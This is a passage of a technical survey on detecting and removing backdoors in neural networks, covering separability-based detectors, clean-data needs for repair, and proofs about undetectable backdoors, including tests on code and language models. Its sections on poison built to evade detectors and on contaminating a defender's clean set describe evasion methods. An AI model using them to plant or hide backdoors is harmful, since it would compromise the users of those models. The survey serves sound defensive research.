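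The factor $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ matters most here because it gives little weight to directions in which every class varies a lot, so a small gap in a direction with little variation can stand out. Plain 2-means clustering weights all directions equally and can split a class by lighting instead of separating poisoned examples from clean ones. SPECTRE later used the same weighting idea without clean data.

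At the same 95% detection rate, SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean traffic sign classes and no clean CIFAR-10 classes under the source-specific attack. Tang and colleagues also searched for a trigger that would evade SCAn. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors, they had made no real progress.

SCAn compares classes with one another, which only works if fewer than half of them are targets. An attacker can target more, but on ImageNet this reduced attack success from 99.3% to 58.4% and clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%. SCAn may also detect a poisoned class without correctly identifying the poisoned images in it. In tests by Yue Wang and colleagues, it detected 96% of the ImageNet classes with source-specific poison, but within a class it flagged only 65.1% of the poisoned images, along with 34.5% of the clean ones.

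### Poison designed to blend in

By 2021, SCAn and SPECTRE had detected nearly all the poisoned examples in their inventors' tests. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether poisoned data must separate from clean data, or whether nobody had yet tried hard enough to prevent it. They kept to the scenario in which a user receives the data and trains her whole network from scratch.

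Their two attacks weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. Some triggered images keep their correct labels, as in the source-specific attack, but these images can come from any class. The triggers in the training data are also fainter and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. As a result, the network cannot rely on the trigger alone, and the poisoned images do not cluster together.

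Qi and colleagues compared these attacks with older ones on CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabeled or otherwise harmful images each time. Each cell gives the percentage of those images that the defense removed, then the attack success rate (%) after retraining, both averaged over three runs.

| Attack | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 99.9 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 100 / 1.1 | 99.1 / 1.0 | 100 / 0.8 |
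| Blended image | 89.0 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 0 / 87.8 | 0 / 87.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 |
| Clean-label | 93.6 | 94.4 / 40.8 | 33.3 / 62.2 | 66.7 / 32.9 | 100 / 1.6 |
| Source-specific | 96.5 | 62.9 / 96.4 | 33.1 / 65.2 | 100 / 0.5 | 100 / 1.7 |
| New attack, blended | 76.5 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 0 / 76.0 | 0 / 78.2 | 6.9 / 69.0 |
| New attack, patches | 97.5 | 10.0 / 93.1 | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 94.8 |

None of the four defenses stopped either new attack. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in the older attacks shown here and almost none in the new ones. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned network's 92.0%, so it would not have alerted the user.

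The table also gives the missing figures for spectral signatures on source-specific poison. The method removed 62.9% of the poisoned images, but the 56 or so that remained were enough for the backdoor to succeed 96.4% of the time. In one of the 2018 tests, 57 missed images had been harmless, so the share of poison that a method removes can be a poor guide to whether the backdoor survives.

Using less poison alone would not have achieved the same effect. When Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary blended attack to 50 images, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them and left the attack with a success rate of 8.7%. When they left the correctly labeled triggered images out of the new blended attack, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison and cut the success rate to 9.1%.

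Adding more correctly labeled images makes the poison harder to find but also weakens the backdoor, whose success rate fell from 89.0% with none to 56.5% with 450. With around 1,000 harmful images, the trigger became conspicuous in the representation again. Even at 150, a classifier given labels for which images were poisoned could still detect a difference between the two groups. A better defense may therefore be possible, although the user doesn't have those labels.

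### Attackers who also control the training

These results count against the defenses even under their own threat model, which doesn't require the attacker to use wrong labels, one trigger for all the poison, or triggers that work on every class. An attacker who only supplies data can therefore violate the separability assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly conclude that defenses of this kind work against a broad range of attacks but not against an attacker who knows how the defenses work.

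In another group of attacks, the attacker also controls the training. Yue Wang and colleagues describe one by Tan and Shokri that changes the training objective so that poisoned and clean examples receive similar representations, which hides the poison from defenses that try to tell them apart. When Wang and colleagues tested this attack, the network lost much of its accuracy as the representations were made more similar, and PiDAn still flagged the poisoned class.

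Papers often cite both groups of attacks as evidence that separation-based defenses are broken, but the two groups affect users differently. Spectral signatures and activation clustering were never presented as protection against an attacker who runs the training. A user who trains the network herself on data from someone else can disregard attacks that need a special training objective, but not those by Qi and colleagues, which need only the access her data supplier already has.

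### Spectral signatures on programs

Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models that read and write computer code, which are often trained on public repositories. An attacker can add a trigger to code in these repositories without changing what the program does, for example by inserting lines that never run or by renaming variables, so testing the program will not reveal the trigger.

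An earlier adaptation for code scored each example along ten or more directions instead of one. Later studies mostly reused settings from earlier work and reported disappointing results. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether those settings caused the poor results. Their models write short descriptions of programs, so the backdoor produces an output chosen by the attacker rather than a target label. They tested a fixed trigger, one with random variations, and one that adapts to each program, each at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defense, all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time.

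They tried 28 versions of the defense against each attack. The versions differed in the number of directions (1 to 50), the model that computed the representations, and the share of the data the user removed (10% or 15%). The usual settings were not the best for two thirds of the attacks, and the best settings lowered the success of those attacks by a further 41.67 percentage points on average. The largest gap they highlight is for the randomly varied trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, where attack success was still 100% with the usual settings but 4.29% with better ones.

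Some of the reported failures of spectral signatures on code may therefore be due to poor tuning. But no single group of settings was best for every attack, and the good settings differed between low and high poisoning rates. Earlier studies had picked settings by the share of poison removed, but Le and colleagues found that this share was only weakly related to the attack success rate after retraining. This agrees with the image results, where removing most of the poison sometimes made no difference.

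The user would still have to find the good settings herself. Le and colleagues suggest distinguishing low poisoning rates from high ones by comparing the model's performance on clean and poisoned test sets. A researcher who planted the backdoor can do this, but a user who received the data and doesn't know the trigger can't make a poisoned test set.

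## How much clean data the user needs, and how clean

A user who receives a finished model has no training data to search for poisoned examples, so she needs trusted data of her own. Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse both assume she has it, because the user in *BadNets* had already kept back a validation set for her acceptance test. But data that is good enough for measuring accuracy may not work for repairing a model, because there is too little of it, it comes from a different source than the training data, or it contains a few poisoned examples. Later experiments have examined all three problems, some more closely than others.

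### What the early experiments used

Liu and two colleagues do not state how many clean examples they used for fine-pruning. They give only the split between training and test data, with test sets of about 12,800 faces, 1,684 spoken digits and 1,724 traffic sign images, though they say the validation set follows the same distribution as the training data. All three later co-wrote *NNoculation* with Veldanda, which gives exact sizes. For digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces, the clean set was about a tenth the size of the training set, or 450 to 500 images per class for digits and CIFAR-10 but only nine per person for faces.

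Wang and colleagues used more data. They used half of the test set for the trigger search and a tenth of the training set for unlearning (all of it for PubFig). The following counts are based on the dataset sizes they report, with the average number of images per class in parentheses.

| Model | Trigger search with test data | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5,000 (500) | at least 5,000 (500) |
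| Traffic signs | 6,315 (147) | 3,529 (82) |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 32,075 (25) | 37,565 (29) |
| Faces (PubFig) | 325 (5) | 5,850 (90) |
| Faces (Trojan Attack) | 5,000 (2) | 262,200 (100) |

Detection evidently needs much less data than repair did in these tests. Two pictures per person were enough to find the backdoors in the Trojan Attack models. The search pushes every image toward whichever label the user is testing, so it doesn't use the correct labels, and unlabeled pictures should be enough. Unlearning does need correct labels, and Wang and colleagues write that it is generally insensitive to the amount of training data, but they give no figures.

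In the activation clustering paper, Chen and colleagues object that trusted data costs too much, noting that the defenses in *Neural Trojans* required between 10,000 and 60,000 trusted digits. The upper figure is the entire MNIST training set. The seriousness of this objection depends on the user. A customer who outsources training on her own data may already have all 60,000 digits, while someone who downloads a model from a repository may have none.

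### Recovering inputs from the model itself

In *DeepInspect*, Huili Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) tried to help the second kind of user. They argue that training data often contains personal information, so publishers rarely distribute it with the model. They criticize Neural Cleanse for needing a clean training set, which is a little unfair given how well it worked with test images. But a user with no images at all cannot run Neural Cleanse.

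Their user knows the size of the input and the number of classes, and can see the model's confidence in each label for any input she submits. The method has three steps:

1. Recover a substitute dataset by model inversion. For each label $t$, the user searches for inputs $x$ that minimize $c(x) = 1 - f_t(x) + \text{AuxInfo}(x)$, where $f_t(x)$ is the model's confidence in $t$ and the last term can hold any extra constraints. The result is a set of inputs that the model confidently assigns to $t$.
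2. Train a generator $G(z, t)$, a network that turns random noise $z$ and a label $t$ into a trigger. Adding this trigger to a recovered input should make the model answer $t$.
3. Compare the sizes of the triggers for all labels and flag any label whose trigger is abnormally small.

The generator minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{trigger}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}} + \gamma_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, \|G(z,t)\|_1 - \tau)\big].$$

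The first term is small when the triggers work, and the second is small when triggered inputs are hard to tell from the recovered inputs. The third penalizes triggers larger than a threshold $\tau$ that the user chooses. The outlier test is a variant of Neural Cleanse's with the same cutoff of 2, but it measures spread only among the labels below the median. DeepInspect therefore needs no clean dataset, but it still assumes that the attacker's trigger is small compared with the changes needed for other labels.

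Huili Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five backdoored models, with triggers covering 1% to 7% of the image. It flagged all five and none of the matching clean models. They also ran Neural Cleanse on the recovered inputs. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse missed square triggers of 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixels, while DeepInspect found every size they tried. Wang and colleagues had detected squares up to 14×14 with real images, so the recovered inputs probably made Neural Cleanse worse. Huili Chen and colleagues report that the two methods perform comparably when real clean data is available.

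DeepInspect can also repair the model without any data. The user adds generated triggers to 15% of the recovered inputs without changing their labels, then fine-tunes the model on the mixture for ten passes. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Model | Before repair | After repair without clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.8 / 100 | 99.1 / 7.4 |
| Traffic signs | 96.1 / 98.9 | 97.1 / 8.8 |
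| ResNet-18, 1,000 classes* | 85.9 / 98.3 | 86.6 / 9.4 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, square) | 70.8 / 99.9 | 70.1 / 9.7 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, watermark) | 71.4 / 97.4 | 70.9 / 8.9 |

\* Accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five.

Attack success falls to about 3% when the defense uses real clean data. Without that data, it is four to seven percentage points higher and clean accuracy hardly changes, a small loss for a user who has no other option.

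These tests do not address the risk that the user's substitute data will contain the trigger. She recovers the data from a model that the attacker built, using inversion to search for any input that the model confidently assigns to a given label. For the target label, an input with the trigger meets that criterion very well. If the user then trained on this input with the target label, she would reinforce the backdoor. The results suggest that this was not a serious problem in the five models, but Huili Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to cause it.

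### Repair with fewer examples

Most later work on repair assumes the user has some clean data, but less than work in 2019 assumed. According to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), the typical assumption is a clean set equal to 5% of the training data.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, compared several repairs under this condition. In their own method, NAD, the user first fine-tunes a copy of the received model on her clean data. This copy is the teacher. She then trains the original model, the student, on the same data while making it match the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image activates a layer. If $A(F^l)$ is the map for layer $l$, with subscripts $T$ for teacher and $S$ for student, the loss for an image is

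$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\beta$ sets the weight of the matching.

Across six attacks, average attack success fell from 99.0% to 67.0% with fine-pruning, 37.4% with plain fine-tuning and 7.2% with NAD. Each repair lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points. When the clean set grew to 20% of the training data, NAD brought attack success close to zero.

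Scarce data does not explain why fine-pruning did so badly, because fine-tuning had the same images. Yige Li and colleagues suspect that the last convolutional layer of their network had too few neurons for pruning to separate the backdoor from the clean task. How the user trains seems to matter more than whether she has 5% or 10% of the data. In the Neural Cleanse tests, a single pass, usually over 10% of the training data, barely weakened the *BadNets* backdoors. Yige Li and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes on 5%, cropping the images and blanking out parts of them at random, and reduced a *BadNets* backdoor's success rate to 17.2%. They suggest that some of these alterations resembled the trigger, so the model unlearned it by accident.

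The original NAD results may be too favorable, because Yige Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, and a real user doesn't know which attack she faces. When Veldanda and colleagues tried NAD on the CIFAR-10 model with the two-part trigger, attack success stayed at 99%. On the face model with three triggers and three targets, the lipstick trigger still worked 75.7% of the time, and clean accuracy dropped by 9%.

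Veldanda and colleagues also tested their own method, *NNoculation*, with a quarter, half and three quarters of the usual clean set. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, after both steps of the method.

| Backdoor | Full set, images per class | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 9 | 85.6 / 33.7 | 87.6 / 11.1 | 90.1 / 2.3 | 92.0 / 0 |
| Faces, lipstick | 9 | 88.4 / 3.8 | 89.3 / 2.5 | 92.5 / 0 | 93.2 / 0 |
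| Traffic signs, Post-it note | 90 | 91.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 0 | 91.3 / 0 | 93.0 / 0 |
| ImageNet, red square | 25 | 66.5 / 0 | 67.0 / 0 | 67.8 / 0 | 68.3 / 0 |

With a quarter of the data, about two pictures per person, only the sunglasses backdoor remained a serious threat. That model's clean accuracy also fell, from 97.9% before the repair to 85.6%.

The second step of this repair uses triggered inputs that the user has collected from the attacker. The size of the clean set matters more for a user who has to rely on the first step alone. In the sunglasses model, the first step left attack success at 35.2% with the full set and 87.4% with a quarter of it. On ImageNet, however, it left attack success at 43.5% with the full set but only 22.9% with three quarters of it, so chance plays a considerable part in these results.

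On the full face set, training a new network on nine pictures per person would lower accuracy by 17%, according to Veldanda and colleagues. This loss is why the user starts with an untrusted model. With much more clean data and enough computing power, she could train her own model and would not need a repair.

Work from 2025 has further reduced the amount of clean data required. *NT-ML* (2025) compares several defenses with clean sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data, and results improved as the sets grew. At 5%, nearly all the repaired models had a clean accuracy above 80%, and going to 10% helped mainly against two attacks, one of them clean-label. The paper's own method had a clear lead at 1%, which shrank as the other defenses got more data. The kind of attack still made a large difference, with the worst failures coming mostly from clean-label attacks.

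*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports almost the same attack success after the defense whatever the size of the clean set. In one comparison, the method cut the success of a *BadNets* trigger from 87.0% to 1.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.7% to 89.7%. It did worse against a blended trigger, cutting its success from 85.4% to 9.5% and lowering clean accuracy from 90.9% to 77.2%.

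Some methods need only a few dozen clean examples because they don't train on them. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) uses them only to help the user choose among candidate models. On a two-class task with short texts, the chosen candidates still had low attack success when the clean set was cut from 50 to 20 examples per class. Small clean sets have also become common in defenses for data recipients, who in 2018 were expected to have none. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), for example, assumes that the user trains the model herself and has about ten trusted examples per class.

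### Clean data from another source

In nearly all these experiments, the clean examples come from the same collection as the training data. Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data unrealistic for models that publishers distribute to large numbers of users. They recommend that researchers assume access only to examples that have the same distribution but were not in the training set. Even this may be optimistic for someone who downloads a model and takes her own test photographs, since those may have a different distribution.

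*REFINE* (2025) directly tests a mismatch between the user's clean data and the model's training data. The method leaves the received model unchanged and trains a second network to transform every input before it reaches the model. In this test, the model was a CIFAR-10 classifier with a *BadNets* backdoor, and the clean images came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories but a different distribution. Attack success fell from 100% to 1.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.4%. With matching data, a similar model had a clean accuracy between 89.5% and 91.1%, depending on the size of the second network, and attack success between 0.6% and 1.4%. The mismatch therefore had little effect on backdoor removal and lowered clean accuracy by perhaps one or two points.

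The images had no labels, so the method used the received model's predictions as labels. This works because a backdoored model has to be accurate on trigger-free inputs to pass the acceptance test.

This was a mild mismatch, with the same categories and one simple trigger. A user who had a model for U.S. traffic signs but only photographs of Swedish ones would face a much wider gap. DeepInspect's recovered inputs are arguably the most extreme mismatch, since they need not resemble real images, yet they still allowed a fairly good repair. The evidence on mismatch is thin, but none of it suggests that a repair requires closely matched data.

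### A few poisoned examples in the clean set

Poison in the clean set is much more damaging. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested established defenses after adding a few poisoned examples to the data that the defender trusts. They tried two defenses that repair a model, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, on a traffic sign classifier whose *BadNets* backdoor worked 97.4% of the time. Both train the model on clean images with an added trigger. They also tested MNTD, which judges whether a whole model has a backdoor, and a detector that looks for poisoned images by their frequency patterns.

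| Defense | Poison in the clean set | Measure | Pure set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (50% is chance) | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Share of poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.1% |

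With I-BAU, eight poisoned images in a set of 1,000 reversed most of the repair. Both I-BAU and Neural Cleanse train the model to give triggered images their correct labels, but a poisoned image pairs the attacker's real trigger with the target label and so trains the model to keep the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues explain that I-BAU adds triggers to fewer of the clean images than Neural Cleanse does, so a few poisoned images outweigh them more easily.

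This risk depends on where the user gets her clean set. If she outsources training but has never shared her validation set, the attacker cannot contaminate it. The risk is greatest if she takes the clean set from the untrusted data. With a poisoning rate of 5%, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 50 poisoned ones, more than enough to defeat either repair.

Checking the images by hand may not make them clean enough. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 experts from three data labeling companies and gave each a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 100 were poisoned. When the attack changed both the image and the label, as in *BadNets*, the experts missed 10.8% of the poisoned images. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images across all the attacks. At these rates, an inspected set would keep about 11 poisoned images and 820 clean ones, or 1.3% poison, more than the 0.8% that defeated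 I-BAU. When the poisoned images had correct labels, the experts missed over 86% of them, hardly better than guessing. The study used only CIFAR-10, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with sharper images.

Automatic selection wasn't reliable either. Zeng and colleagues used five existing scoring methods to choose the images that looked least suspicious. Selection by spectral signature scores did slightly worse than random selection against two of four attacks.

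Their own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the part the user keeps and $L(\theta, z)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$, it seeks

$$\mathcal{B}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{B}} \sum_{z \notin \mathcal{B}} L(\theta^*(\mathcal{B}), z), \qquad \theta^*(\mathcal{B}) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}} L(\theta, z).$$

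A model trained only on clean stop signs will have a high loss on a stop sign labeled as a speed limit, so poisoned examples should end up outside $\mathcal{B}$. Trying every split is impossible, so the method learns a weight for each example, averages several runs, and keeps the examples with the highest weights. The selected sets were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks and large enough for the defenses to work.

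Meta-Sift also relies on an added assumption, that a model trained on clean examples fits poisoned ones poorly. It requires the untrusted dataset, which the recipient of a model often doesn't have. But it can discard nearly every doubtful example because, as Zeng and colleagues note, a clean set of less than 1% of the training data can be enough to repair the model.

On this evidence, purity matters most, size comes second, and match appears to matter least, although researchers have tested match least. Removing three quarters of the clean images raised attack success from 0% to 33.7% in the worst of Veldanda and colleagues' four cases, while replacing fewer than one in a hundred raised it from 12.6% to 81.8% with I-BAU. The comparison is rough because the repairs and models differed, but the gap is large. A user who is unsure about some of her clean data would probably do better to discard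 it than to keep it for a larger set.

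## Proofs about what a recipient can detect, from 2022

Each of the four early defenses relies on an assumption about the backdoor that its threat model does not guarantee, and attackers later found ways to violate most of these assumptions. Still, every defense may need some assumption of this kind. Experiments cannot settle the question, because each one tests only particular attacks. From 2022, researchers in cryptography and learning theory tried to prove what a user can and cannot detect.

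### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, as the user in *BadNets* does. The company keeps a secret backdoor key. Only someone with this key knows how to trigger the backdoor by changing an application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

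Their definition of "undetectable" compares two ways of training. Let $h$ be the classifier that an honest trainer produces and $\tilde h$ the one that the attacker produces. The backdoor is undetectable if every test $A$ that runs in polynomial time satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $A = 1$ means that the test reports a backdoor, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than any inverse power of the problem size $n$. A test that catches the backdoored classifier must then raise almost as many false alarms on honest ones. Measuring accuracy is also a test of this kind, so the backdoored classifier has to do about as well as an honest one on the bank's data.

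The guarantee depends on what the test may examine. A user with query access can only submit inputs and see the answers, while a user with full access also has the weights and the training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, undetectability under full access is strictly stronger, because a user with the weights can run every query herself. Goldwasser and colleagues proved three results:

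| What the user can examine | Models covered | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to inputs she submits | Any classifier | Inverting a one-way function |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Finding short vectors in a lattice |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Finding a planted clique |

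A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on how hard it is to find short vectors in one. A planted clique is a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

The query-access result applies to every classifier, but it does not cover the model recipient in *BadNets*, who has the weights. Eggen and colleagues point out that anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover the backdoor used in this result. The recipient still could not activate it, because without the key no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. Trigger reverse-engineering would therefore fail even if the recipient had already found the backdoor in the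 weights.

The results for full access do apply to the user who receives a model, but only for much simpler networks than those in the early experiments. The hidden layer's weights are random numbers, and training changes only the output layer. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the training followed her instructions would therefore not protect the user unless she also supplied or checked those numbers. A user who receives data and trains the model herself generates the numbers, so this attack does not threaten her.

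### How far the undetectability results reach

The theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, but they don't make ordinary ones, such as the yellow square on a stop sign, any harder to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning the data are probably detectable, and cite spectral signatures as the reason.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the full-access results cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pre-trained model's weights are fixed and have no such distribution, so the definition of undetectability provides no honest model to compare it with. Later researchers extended undetectability to arbitrary networks by using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code hides how it works. This approach remains impractical, and even the honest networks would have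 to contain obfuscated programs.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report another weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key to the 2022 backdoor for cosine networks can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's own, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, even though it is undetectable.

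Their own theorem covers deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that shortens it and stays fixed during training. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Under these conditions, even a user with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ in telling a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, where $n$ is the length of the input and $m$ the length of the first layer's output. If the layer shortens 10,000 numbers to 100, the bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so it is fairly loose unless the compression is strong.

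This backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a distant one that produces almost the same output, which could cause false matches in a sensitive system. Unlike the backdoor in *BadNets*, it does not send triggered inputs to a target label. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer's network is hardly different, and the trainer's advantage is knowing where the pairs are.

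### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot tell whether her model has a backdoor can still try to remove one, as fine-pruning does. Goldwasser and colleagues examined two ways of doing this in 2022. One was to continue training the model. They proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent cannot change at all, whatever the training data. Such a network is an extreme case of the starting point for training that *Fine-Pruning* could not rule out. However, the converted network has one more layer, which a user who specified the architecture would notice, and the theorem does not cover pruning.

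The other treatment adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. If the correct labels vary smoothly, this neutralizes any trigger that changes the input much less than the noise does. Adding more noise lowers accuracy. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a trigger that makes a larger change, so the user again has to assume that the trigger is small.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found a way to avoid assumptions about the trigger. They compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. By their definition, a defense succeeds only if the treated model behaves essentially like a clean model chosen independently of the received one.

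This works under two conditions. First, the received model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of clean examples, much as in the acceptance test of *BadNets*. Second, the inputs must come from a known distribution, and their correct labels must follow a suitably simple rule. The user has to assume the second condition, but it depends only on the task, and the attacker controls only the model.

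The linear case shows how the method works. Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of an input with $n$ entries, and the user wants the output for an input $x^*$ that may contain a trigger.

1. She picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, in such a way that each point by itself looks like an ordinary random input.
2. She asks the received model for its output at both points. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so both answers are probably close to correct.
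3. She extends the straight line through the two answers to $x^*$ and reads off the value there.
4. She repeats this several times and takes the median.

She never queries the model at $x^*$ itself. Adding noise would mean querying it close to $x^*$, where an attacker can falsify every answer. The number of queries does not grow with $n$, and she needs no labelled examples beyond those for the accuracy check, whereas training a new linear model would take on the order of $n$. However, errors grow along the line, so to get an answer within $\delta$ of the correct one, she needs a model that is within $\delta/20n$ of correct on most inputs. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the error can grow by a factor on the order of $(nd^2)^d$.

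A related method produces a whole clean model for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. It uses the received model only to find which combinations of input entries matter, then estimates their weights from clean examples.

Nobody has shown that the labels of street signs or faces follow rules this simple, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They also prove that some conditions are necessary, because removing a backdoor through queries is about as hard as training a new model if the inputs may follow any distribution or the labels have no structure. They leave open whether a user who also examines the weights could do better.

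### A game between attacker and defender

Because some backdoored models look exactly like honest ones, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. She judges a single input while the model is in use, and has a complete description of the model. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$.
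2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, with equal probability, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

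$$\max\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F}))\big).$$

The VC dimension $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can label in every possible way. The defender almost always wins if the backdoor changes the function's output on far fewer than one in $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ inputs.

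The recipient labels random inputs with the suspicious model and trains a new function on them. If the backdoor affects at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, a sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ will usually contain none of the affected ones. She trains many functions, each on a fresh sample, and flags the input in question if their majority vote disagrees with the model. Simpler classes of functions need fewer examples, so the method works when the class is simple enough to learn from a sample of this size, which can be larger when the backdoor is rarer.

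A defender with limited computing power can do the same for any class that she can learn efficiently. If one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, she cannot win reliably for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because it includes circuits in which an attacker can hide the change even from someone who reads the whole circuit.

The favorable results require a random trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, $f$ and $f^*$ could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was the original. In outsourced training the attacker does choose it, so the results do not apply directly.

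### Backdoors and natural features in training data

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a data recipient cannot tell a trigger from a natural feature without making some assumption. Methods that treat poisoned examples as outliers borrow from robust statistics. Guarantees in that field depend on knowing the structure of the clean data, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model toward answering "cat". A collector could plausibly have gathered a data set in which some cats wear hats without any attacker being involved. A defense that removed these pictures would also have to remove other rare but legitimate features. The argument rests more on examples than on a formal proof, but it is hard to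 see what in the data alone could distinguish planted hats from ones that occurred naturally.

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore adopt an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

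the effect of adding one more such example. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, they argue, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defense would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

To estimate the strength of each feature, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They then removed the examples that seemed to support the strongest feature. Across eight attacks, the defense raised accuracy on triggered images from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83.1% and 85.1%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

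The assumption initially failed in one of the eight cases, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the training set presumably contained enough poisoned images for the network to learn the trigger, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. The researchers could diagnose the failure because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real user would not know this. An effective trigger must be strong for some value of $k$, but not necessarily the value at which the user measures it.

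### Rules that the attacker plants through labels

A theorem from October 2026 favors the defender. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker whose rule for recognizing triggers enters the training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A user with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule by repeating the attacker's training, if she has as many examples as the attacker used, each labelled by whether it contains a trigger. This works because a procedure that plants the rule also learns it. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule in this way if it is too hard to learn.

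Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction became effective together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule depended on a key chosen to make it hard to learn.

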